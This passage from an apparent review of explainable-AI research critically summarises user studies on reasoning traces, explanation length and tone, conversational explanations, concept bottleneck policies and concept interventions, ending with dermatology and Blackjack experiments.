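People who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. But each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 14 percentage points, such as the 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted, could easily be due to chance.

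In both experiments, two-sided text led people to accept fewer wrong answers and fewer right answers than one-sided text did. Two-sided text resembles the hypothesis-driven support that Miller proposed, except that both of its arguments may contain false statements.

### Showing the model's working

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with showing the answer alone, and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right. If the pattern held up in a larger experiment, it would mean that traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

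Some of their other results are less encouraging. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and only 36% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). A trace that people found helpful was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right.

Visible reasoning can also distract people from their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. They decided on each one alone before seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20, people and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the last 20, people also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI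 did not have this rating.

People agreed with the AI on 77.3% of the last 20 candidates when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning. Part of that difference may arise because people who saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, where agreeing with the AI was usually wise.

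The reasoning shown in this experiment was a tidied version of Gemini's trace, and every argument in it supported the recommendation. Nothing participants read gave them reasons to doubt the advice or prompted them to consider what else they knew. A message such as "this recommendation ignores personality fit" might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which faults in reasoning people notice by planting errors in text written by GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images. Each of 800 people saw one picture and description of a social situation, a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning for it. They then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

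| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or detail | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People caught most contradictions and made-up statements, which they could find by comparing the sentences with each other or with the picture. They missed most omissions, which leave nothing on the page to compare. They were also almost as likely to agree with the verdict when a step was missing. Ordinary readers would probably catch fewer errors, because nobody normally asks them whether the text contains one.

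Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. They are a particular concern when agents summarise long tasks. A summary of several hundred actions has to leave most of them out, and a reader who did not watch the work may not notice that an important one is missing. This concern is inferred from results on short arguments about pictures, and an experiment with real work summaries could give different results.

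### Length and tone

Longer explanations make people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at judging whether those answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o-mini were to be right. Some people saw the models' usual explanations, while others saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and expressed confidence.

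The researchers measured judgement by how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. People who read the usual explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, scored 75% to 78%. In the second experiment, people were more confident when explanations were longer, but they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

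The confidence of the wording also had a large effect, which can be useful if the wording matches the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a match by selecting cases in which hesitant wording accompanied a low probability and confident wording a high one. In those cases, people's confidence better predicted whether the model was right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They lacked the specialist knowledge to choose among the other three options, even when they knew the model was probably wrong. Knowing that the model is probably wrong could still help someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

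Confident wording unrelated to accuracy only discourages people from checking. Park and colleagues found that words such as "clearly" and "definitely" lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed, so an opinion survey would not have detected the effect.

Other aspects of tone affect decisions less predictably. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) compared neutral explanations with formal, authoritative, casual, humorous and romantic ones. Tone changed people's opinions on controversial topics such as whether schools should set homework. For film recommendations and predictions of reoffending, the effect depended on characteristics such as age and personality. Questions about homework and taste in films have no correct answer, so most of these results show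 that tone influenced decisions but not whether it made them better or worse.

### Asking the AI questions

A fixed explanation may not answer a reader's question. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) gave 120 people heatmaps and similar explanations from three image classifiers. The classifiers gave identical answers on the images shown, so people had to understand the explanations to work out which classifier would be most accurate on new images. Half the participants then discussed the explanations in an online chat, and half read about them for 15 minutes. Only the people who chatted became better at choosing the most accurate classifier.

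The chat partner was a human expert pretending to be an AI, so the result shows the value of a knowledgeable partner but leaves open whether a language model would be one.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested a real language model. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 70% of them. One group saw the advice without an explanation. Other groups could explore five types of explanation through a dashboard, a scripted chat or a free chat with GPT-4, which put the results into words. (A fifth group had a scripted chat that also referred to the person's own reasons, which made no significant difference.)

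| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when only they were right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time for the whole study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who chatted with GPT-4 almost always gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed, significantly more often than people with the dashboard. The GPT-4 group also had the least accurate idea of which features the AI relied on. The researchers added this group after registering their plan, so the comparison needs repeating.

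The difference between the two tasks may explain part of the contrast. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people had no recommendation to accept, so they had to understand the explanations. People judging loan applicants could accept the advice without understanding it, as Buçinca and colleagues found when people judged plates of food. Being able to ask questions did not stop people from doing this.

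### What changes with a more accurate model?

The overall accuracy figures from these experiments are out of date because current models make fewer mistakes on such questions. Kim and colleagues deliberately made the AI wrong half the time, as did Palod and colleagues. Si and colleagues used a model from 2023, and even the newest models whose text people read in these experiments, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

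The separate figures for right and wrong answers are more useful. If a persuasive form of text raises people's accuracy by *g* points when the AI is right and lowers it by *l* points when the AI is wrong, it improves decisions overall as long as the AI is right in more than *l* / (*g* + *l*) of cases. The table applies this formula to the three experiments.

| More persuasive form | Alternative | Effect when AI is right | Effect when AI is wrong | Better overall if AI accuracy exceeds |
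|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | Answer alone | +11.0 | −4.6 | 29% |
| Explanation and sources (Kim and colleagues) | Sources alone | +6.5 | −8.7 | 57% |
| One-sided argument (Si and colleagues) | Both sides | +14 | −21 | 60% |
| One-sided argument (Palod and colleagues) | Both sides | +6.3 | −11.1 | 64% |
| Verdict and explanation (Si and colleagues) | Passages alone | +8 | −19 | 70% |

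By this arithmetic, the more persuasive form is the better choice in every row if the AI is right 95% of the time. The thresholds are rough because they come from small differences in small groups. They also assume that people would respond to a more accurate model in the same way, and that its remaining errors would be as easy to spot.

The thresholds also apply only if all mistakes do equal harm. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold in the last row would rise from 70% to 96%. So a person checking the dose of a drug should open the source, even if reading the explanation would be reasonable for trivia.

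## How does a concept-based policy work?

A language model's stated reasons may have played no part in its answer, but a concept-based policy chooses its action only from the named properties, or concepts, that it has predicted. The list of concepts that a person reads is therefore also the information the policy acted on. In symbols,

π(s) = f(g(s))

where *g*, the concept predictor, turns the state *s* into concept values, and *f* turns those values into an action. In DoorKey, a simple video game, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. From an image of the rooms, *g* might produce "facing: east; key: held; door: closed", and *f* might then choose "open the door".

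Usually both *g* and *f* are neural networks, so a person can read only the concepts passed between them. For example, a person can see that the policy classified the door as closed, but not which pixels produced that classification.

A concept intervention replaces a value in the list and runs *f* again. If *g* labels an open door "closed", the agent may keep trying to open it. If someone changes the value to "open", the agent can walk through. A person can also enter a false value to see what the agent would do if that value were true. Editing a heatmap would not change the agent's action, because the model does not use the heatmap to decide.

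### From X-rays to robots and video games

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) was the first systematic study of such corrections, using models that classify images. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The X-ray model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary neural network, but the best bird model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

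To test interventions, Koh and colleagues had a program replace predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They suggest a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say showing this would take careful studies with people.

The benefit depended on how the model was trained. Training *f* on true concept values gave the best results with a fully corrected list, but slightly worse results without corrections. When *f* and *g* were trained together with too little weight on getting the concepts right, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. The value labelled "bone spur" no longer matched what a radiologist means by the term.

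*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to policies for robots playing tag, in which a team of defenders had to keep attackers away from a goal. The concepts included each opponent's position and orientation, which opponent to chase, and whether the attackers were coming from the left or the right. When the researchers fixed the attackers' strategy at "left", the defenders moved that way, which showed that the concepts influenced their behaviour.

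| Defenders' policy (two against two) | Games won in simulation | Games won with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 19% | 35% |
| Concept-based | 83% | 25% |
| Concept-based, every concept corrected | 84% | 95% |

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, so the policy misjudged the concepts, and correcting its concept estimates restored its performance. A program made these corrections at every time step, which a person could hardly do during a game. The real-robot figures come from only 20 games each, but a rise from 25% to 95% is too large to be due to chance. The policy without concepts did no worse on the real robots than in simulation because it had learned to drive in circles, tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.

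Reading the concepts can also reveal that a policy has learned the wrong lesson. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces agents that first list the objects on the screen, then calculate relations between them, such as distance, and then choose an action. These agents matched or beat ordinary neural networks on nine Atari games.

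In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which worked because that paddle almost always tracks the ball. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, both this agent and the ordinary neural networks played no better than at random. Heatmaps for the ordinary networks had looked reasonable because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

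Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use. This changes the policy permanently, whereas a concept intervention changes one value for one decision. The researchers themselves chose what to remove, and they read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, which is not possible with a camera in the real world.

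Training *g* also requires examples labelled with the correct concept values. Training may involve millions of states, and earlier methods needed a label for every one. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to between 300 and 5,000 labels in five games, with almost no loss of performance. It skips near-identical states and collects labels for states where several concept predictors give different outputs. It also collects new labels as the policy improves, because the improved policy reaches states that earlier versions never did.

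With GPT-4o's labels instead of perfect ones, the policy earned 83% of the best possible reward in DoorKey and 88% in a game about avoiding moving obstacles, but less than 25% in the other three. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably label images more accurately.

### Which concepts does a policy need?

Someone still has to decide which concepts go on the list. A long list is hard to read, but a short one may leave out something important. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Raman, Milani and Fang, gives a way to choose a fixed number of concepts from a larger set. The policy can't distinguish two states that have the same values for every chosen concept, so it must treat them alike. A concept therefore matters if dropping it would merge states that need different actions. In DoorKey, the agent's direction matters because the right move depends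 on it, whereas the colour of the walls has no effect on the right move.

Raman and colleagues use Q-values to measure how much harm a merger could do. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows a given policy, here the best one. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less.

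The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference between their Q-values for the same action:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ | Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a) |

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set merges. If ε is zero, every merged pair offers the same prospects whatever the agent does, so treating the two states alike costs nothing. Otherwise, the loss from using the concepts instead of the full state is at most

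2ε / (1 − γ)²

This bound comes from Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, and the proof has three steps:

1. Treating merged states as one can misjudge a Q-value by up to ε at each step. Adding up these errors, with later ones discounted, gives at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The policy may overrate one action by that amount and underrate another by the same amount. The action it picks can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
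3. The policy may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ again.

### An example with four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate the idea with four states in a loop, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent can stay or move to either neighbour. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it acts in state 1 or 3, and nothing in state 2 or 4. The best policy is to stay in an odd-numbered state and move out of an even-numbered one.

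A discount of 0.9 reproduces the paper's results. An agent that stays in state 1 forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent in state 2 earns nothing on its first step and then 10 discounted by one step, which is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The other Q-values can be calculated the same way.

| State | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving (either way) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 8.1 | 9 |

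If the policy can use only one concept, and that concept is "even", it treats state 1 the same as state 3 and state 2 the same as state 4. The two states in each pair have the same Q-values, so the policy can still act perfectly, and its average value over the four starting states is 9.5.

"Divisible by 3" separates state 3 from the other states, so the policy must take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. If that action were to stay, a policy starting in state 2 or 4 would never earn a reward. The best policy keeps moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, then stays there. This wastes time only if it starts in state 1, where it should have stayed, or passes through state 1 on the way. The average value falls to about 9.1.

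The paper does not work out the bound for this example, but its definitions give the following figures:

| | "Even" | "Divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction error (ε) | 0 | 1.9 |
| Largest loss the bound allows | 0 | 380 |
| Largest actual loss from any starting state | 0 | 0.9 |

The error of 1.9 is the difference between the value of staying in state 1 (10) and the value of staying in state 2 or 4 (8.1). The bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.1², or 380, although no policy in this example can earn more than 10 in total. Abel and colleagues point out that the bound is meaningless once it reaches the highest possible value. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is useful only if ε is below 0.05.

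The bound therefore confirms that a perfect set of concepts loses no reward, but it gives almost no information about how much reward an imperfect set will lose. Raman and colleagues also present a theorem on interventions, under which a set with lower abstraction error earns at least as much reward as one with higher error, however many concepts a user corrects. But the theorem assumes that lower error means higher reward when all the concepts are accurate, which the bound does not establish. It also compares final rewards, so it does not show that the set with lower error gains more from correction.

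### How the selection algorithm works

The algorithm starts from an ordinary neural-network policy already trained on the task. It records the states this policy visits, estimates their Q-values and calculates the Q-distance between every pair. An optimisation program then searches for the set of concepts that minimises the total Q-distance between merged states. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the original policy takes different actions, or slightly fewer if no set reaches 75%.

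In the four-state loop, "even" has a total of 0. "Divisible by 3" has a total of 3.8 because it merges state 1 with states 2 and 4. The algorithm would choose "even" because its total is lower.

Raman and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the lowest possible abstraction error when an extra rule makes it deal with the most distant pairs first. They dropped this rule in their main experiments because it was too strict and led to worse results in one game. The version they used there minimises the total distance instead of the largest distance, so the proof does not cover it.

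### Does choosing concepts this way help?

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm in five simulated environments, keeping a quarter of the candidate concepts in each. They compared it with choosing concepts at random and with two simpler rules. One rule favours concepts that vary most between states, and the other favours those that best account for differences in Q-values. The table shows how much more reward the algorithm earned than the best of these alternatives.

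| Environment | With perfect concept values | With imperfect values, after simulated corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 159% more | 40% more |
| MiniGrid (the key-and-door game) | 28% more | 87% more |
| Glucose (choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient) | 44% more | not tested |
| Boxing | 5% more | 0.5% more |
| Pong | no gain | 4% more |

The algorithm did poorly on Pong with perfect concept values but well when *g* predicted the concepts from images. In MiniGrid, it consistently chose concepts about the direction the agent was facing, which the two simpler rules left out. That supports the idea behind the method, because where a step forward takes the agent depends on which way it is facing.

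The last column compares policies with different concepts after all of them were corrected, so it does not show how much the corrections helped. In CartPole, correcting half the concepts raised the algorithm's own reward by only 7%, and correcting three-quarters raised it by 30%.

No people took part in these experiments, although the paper concludes that its method improves human–AI collaboration. A program picked half the concepts at random and made them perfectly accurate. In every game except CartPole, the researchers had deliberately undertrained the policies and concept predictors so that there would be more mistakes to correct. The results show that well-chosen concepts lead to higher rewards when the corrections are perfect. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether they notice a wrong concept and know the right value.

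A person would probably not choose which concepts to correct at random, because some matter far more than others. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of its concepts. The agent normally won every game against a standard Go program, but it won only 52% when the researchers replaced its moves with random ones wherever a particular concept was active, which was about 15% of positions. Random moves in so many positions would hurt any player, but doing the same for each of 60 other concepts, one at a time, lowered its win rate by less than five percentage points. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a procedure that corrects the concepts most likely to change the model's answer.

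The algorithm can also reproduce choices that people made by hand. Researchers who use the bird photographs usually work with 112 of the 312 concepts, and the algorithm picked the same 112. The simple rule that favours the most variable concepts also picked them, so this test does not show that the more complicated algorithm is needed.

### When concepts are wrong or missing

Small errors in individual concepts add up. If a policy uses 11 concepts, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all 11 are right only 57% of the time. Many of these errors may not affect the action. In MiniGrid, policies with 95% accurate concepts still scored 93 out of 100. In Pong and Glucose, however, Raman and colleagues found that 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal results. They also proved that no choice of concepts is safe in the worst case, because a few badly placed errors can make the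 two most different states look the same.

Errors in the training labels make later corrections less useful. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares six ways of choosing which concepts to correct. All six became less effective as the researchers added more wrong labels to the training data. Even correcting every concept could not make up for this, since *f* had learned from mislabelled examples.

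Corrections also cannot supply a concept that is not on the list. When Zabounidis and colleagues left the opponents' positions and orientations off the list in training their simulated defenders, the share of games won fell from 83% to 23%. Adding a side channel, which carries unnamed information from the input to *f*, raised the share to 51% on average. But the policy no longer acts on the concepts alone, and nobody can read or correct the unnamed information.

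Information beyond the listed concepts can reach the policy even without a side channel. A concept predictor usually gives a score, such as 0.83 for "door open", and training can lead it to encode other facts about the state in small differences in the score. Researchers call this information leakage, and most regard it as a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is harmless if the model still responds well when its concepts are corrected. Developers can encourage this by also training the model to give the right answer when every concept is correct.

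People will usually correct only a few concepts, and this can make a decision worse. Suppose a model grades arthritis by adding a score for joint narrowing to a score for bone spurs. If it overestimates the narrowing by one point and underestimates the spurs by one point, the total is right. A radiologist who corrects only the narrowing will make the total one point too low, and the grade will be wrong.

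In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with bird photographs. They trained models with 50 concepts and a side channel, and included the extra training on fully corrected lists. A program then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

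That figure overstates the problem, because each order had 49 intermediate points and even a tiny increase at one of them counted as harmful. Verghese and colleagues made these increases rarer and smaller by penalising the model in training whenever an additional correction made its answer worse. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst increase fell by 93%. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

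## Do concept-level explanations improve human decisions?

In the experiments on concept correction, a program corrected the concepts using their true values. A person has to notice that a concept is wrong, know the right value and then decide whether to accept the model's new answer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this, once with skin specialists and once with people playing Blackjack.

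### Skin specialists and Blackjack players

In the first experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten photographs, each showing either a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model gave a diagnosis and a list of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its value. Half the doctors also saw heatmaps for the concepts.

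The model diagnosed seven of the ten photographs correctly, and the doctors were right 78.3% of the time. This is complementary performance only if the doctors would have scored lower alone. No doctors worked alone, and specialists might have scored 78% without help. The effect of the concepts is also unknown, because no doctors saw the diagnosis without them. Doctors with heatmaps scored 81.7% and those without scored 75.0%, but with six people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

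The second experiment, which used Blackjack, did include a group without concepts. Blackjack players try to get cards that add up to more than the dealer's without going over 21. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played one game alone and 14 with a model that suggested whether to take another card, stop or surrender. The model's concepts were the total of the player's cards, whether the player had an ace worth 11, the dealer's first card and whether the dealer had more than one card. Furby and colleagues compared each move with a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the scores.

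Half the participants had an accurate model. The other half had a model trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, which made it worse at reading the cards in the game. Each of the eight groups had about 13 people.

| Share of moves that were right | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone (on its test images) | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| People with the suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
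| People with the move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: people who left the sliders alone | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: people who used them | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Same with heatmaps: people who left the sliders alone | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Same with heatmaps: people who used the sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

People who saw concepts without sliders did better than people who saw only the suggested move, by 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 points with the inaccurate one. Across both models, the difference was just significant (p = 0.042) on a one-tailed test, which tests only for an improvement. The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

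The results from the groups with sliders are another reason to doubt that the concepts helped. These groups saw the same concepts, so they should have benefited too, but they averaged about 83%, compared with 81% for people who saw only the suggested move and 86% for people who saw concepts without sliders. The sliders may have distracted people, or the two groups that saw concepts without sliders may have done well by chance.

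Using the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy. The published table gives overall accuracy as 83.3% for people who used them and 84.7% for people who did not, but the other rows and the text suggest that these two labels are swapped. Furby and colleagues report in the abstract that concept models did not significantly increase accuracy, but their own test found a significant difference between concepts and no concepts. That result is fragile, so the abstract may be closer to the truth.

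Furby and colleagues also misstate the models' task accuracy. They write that people agreed with the models less often than task accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4% would justify, but elsewhere in the paper these figures are the models' accuracy at predicting concepts. The accurate model suggested the right move 98.9% of the time and the inaccurate one 81.3%. People who saw concepts therefore did about as well as the inaccurate model alone and clearly worse than the accurate one, so they would have done better by copying the accurate model.

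### Why correcting a concept may not correct the answer

In the skin experiment, the doctors' changes usually maintained or improved the accuracy of the list of concepts, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and the model weigh concepts differently, so people correct the concepts that matter to them, and these may have little effect on the model's diagnoses.

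Suppose a model adds up the weights of the concepts it detects and diagnoses melanoma if the total is above zero. It misses the scale on a harmless growth, and a doctor corrects the error.

| Concept | Weight in the model | Weight in the doctor's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Black colour: present | +2 | +2 |
| Irregular shape: present | +1 | +1 |
| Scale: corrected to present | −1 | −4 |
| **Total after the correction** | **+2 (melanoma)** | **−1 (harmless)** |

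The correction is accurate and moves the model's total in the right direction, from +3 to +2, but doesn't change the diagnosis. The doctor might conclude that the model is unreliable. In another case, the model's weights might be the better ones.

This explanation is plausible, but Furby and colleagues did not measure how much weight the doctors gave each concept. The evidence comes from 93 changes that seven doctors made over about 32 judgements. The Blackjack results are less informative about this explanation. The accurate model identified nearly every concept correctly, so almost any change would make its list worse, and people's changes did worsen its suggestions. The inaccurate model had errors to fix, and people's changes improved its suggestions or left them about as good.

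People also used the sliders for a different purpose than the program did in Koh and colleagues' experiments. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the person moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. They counted all other changes, such as moving a slider back and forth to see what the model would do, as exploration.

| | Program | Skin specialists | Blackjack players |
|---|---|---|---|
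| Source of the new value | True value in the dataset | Own judgement or curiosity | Own judgement or curiosity |
| Changes that were corrections | All | 48 of 93 | 83 of 243 |
| Concepts changed per case, if any | Up to the whole list | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| People who had sliders but never used them | None | 5 of 12 | 29 of 52 |
| Changes that altered the model's answer | Not comparable | 14 of 93 | 29 of 243 |

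Simulations therefore leave out people who never use the controls and those who try a false value out of curiosity. Such exploration can still teach people how the model behaves. Over time, people made fewer changes to concepts that the Blackjack model had identified correctly, but kept making about two changes per hand when it had got something wrong. They could evidently find its mistakes, though this is easy when the cards are on the screen.

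A person can also correct the concepts and still reject the new answer. In the cases where doctors changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time and with its final diagnosis just as often. The first figure is close to the model's 70% accuracy, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign of well-judged trust, but it does not show that the doctors accepted the right answers. The doctors also chose when to use the sliders, probably when they already had doubts.

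Corrections by people have worked better in other settings. Furby and colleagues describe a system by Mysore and colleagues that recommends documents based on a list of concepts describing the user's interests. When people edited the list, the recommendations became 20–47% more accurate. Human correction suits this task unusually well because people know their own interests better than a model does. In an experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, people removed misleading concepts from models that were being used on images unlike those they were trained on. This worked better than removing concepts at random and nearly as well as retraining, but the participants were repairing a model rather than deciding a single case.

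Even experts may disagree about the right value of a concept. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), clinicians picked the features that justified their diagnosis. The overlap between two clinicians' choices for the same image averaged only 0.28, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), so two doctors using the same model might well correct it in different ways.

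### When people do not know the concepts

A list of concepts does little to help someone who does not know what they mean. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 280 people, most of whom knew nothing about skin cancer, judged whether the lesions in 14 photographs were harmless or malignant. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

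One group saw only the AI's answer. A second group also saw concepts, each with a rating of its strength as evidence, such as "absence of streaks: strong evidence". A third group read what each concept implied, for example that streaks are a definite sign of malignancy, so their absence suggests a harmless lesion. A fourth group got the same text plus an everyday analogy, such as a beak being a definite sign of a bird. The last group could click a button to see the analogy.

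| What people saw with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | Accuracy where they first disagreed with the AI | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 63% | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Concepts | 64% | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| Concepts and what they imply | 65% | 65% | 70% | 35% |
| The same, with analogies | 62% | 51% | 54% | 39% |
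| The same, with analogies on request | 63% | 55% | 58% | 43% |

Final accuracy was almost identical in all five groups and lower than the AI's 71%. Across all participants, the AI's advice raised average accuracy from 56% to 80% on the photographs the AI judged correctly and lowered it from 40% to 22% on the four it got wrong.

Explaining what the concepts imply seems to have helped people when they first disagreed with the AI. They were right in 65% of those cases, while people who saw only the AI's answer were right in 50%. This fits the argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues that people need some knowledge of the task before an explanation can help them judge the answer. The extra sentence gave people the knowledge they lacked about how the concept relates to the diagnosis.

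However, the two groups with analogies read the same sentence and were right in only 51% and 55% of such cases. People who never clicked the button for an analogy saw almost exactly what the third group saw. Either the analogies, and even the option to see one, cancelled the benefit, or the 65% was partly due to chance. The third group also switched to the AI's answer more often than the first group, but its final answers matched the AI's equally often. That suggests it disagreed with the AI more at the start, which would help explain why its final accuracy was hardly better.

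Of the reasons people gave for finding the explanations unhelpful, the most common (42%) was not knowing enough to interpret them. After the task, He and colleagues asked people which concepts go with malignant lesions and which with harmless ones. People who had read the fuller explanations did no better than those who had seen only the names and strengths of the concepts.

The analogies did not solve this problem. Only a quarter of the participants who always saw them found them helpful, compared with half of those who could ask for them. One participant complained that an analogy was "essentially saying water is wet". Saying that streaks suggest cancer the way a beak suggests a bird may convey how strong a sign they are, but it does not help people recognise streaks in a photograph.

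All four kinds of explanation made people slower and increased the mental effort they reported. People who found explanations helpful also trusted the AI more, but their reliance on it was not measurably different.

### Doctors' accuracy and doctors' confidence

Doctors should get more out of concept-level explanations because they already know the concepts. Skin cancer has become a common subject for this research. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, eight of which used text explanations built from concepts that dermatologists know.

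Chanda and colleagues tested concept-level explanations in two experiments on telling melanomas from ordinary moles. In the 2024 experiment, the AI detected visual features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two signs of it. A doctor could therefore follow the last step of the decision by counting the signs. The explanation named the features, outlined them on the image and gave the AI's confidence.

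*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports the second experiment, which used an improved AI and showed only the explanation the AI was most confident about. Accuracy in the table means balanced accuracy, as in the factory experiment.

| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 116 | 76 |
| AI alone (on its test images) | 81% | 86.5% |
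| Doctors alone | 66.2% | not tested |
| Doctors with the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Doctors with the diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Change in accuracy from the explanation | +0.9 points (p = 0.34) | +2.8 points (p = 0.013) |
| Change in doctors' confidence | +12% | not measured |
| Change in trust in the AI | +18% | not measured |

In a 2024 study, explanations made doctors more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the AI, but not significantly more accurate. The increase in confidence may be partly due to the AI's confidence score, which appeared only with the explanations. Doctors' agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, and their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 68%, although the second increase was not significant. Greater confidence without greater accuracy could do harm if it makes a doctor less likely to ask for a second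 opinion.

Each doctor judged 16 photographs, so the 2025 gain amounts to less than half a photograph per doctor. Of the 76 doctors, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The improvement was 3.2 points among the doctors who took part online and 2.3 points among the 25 who came to a laboratory. The laboratory result was not statistically significant in such a small group.

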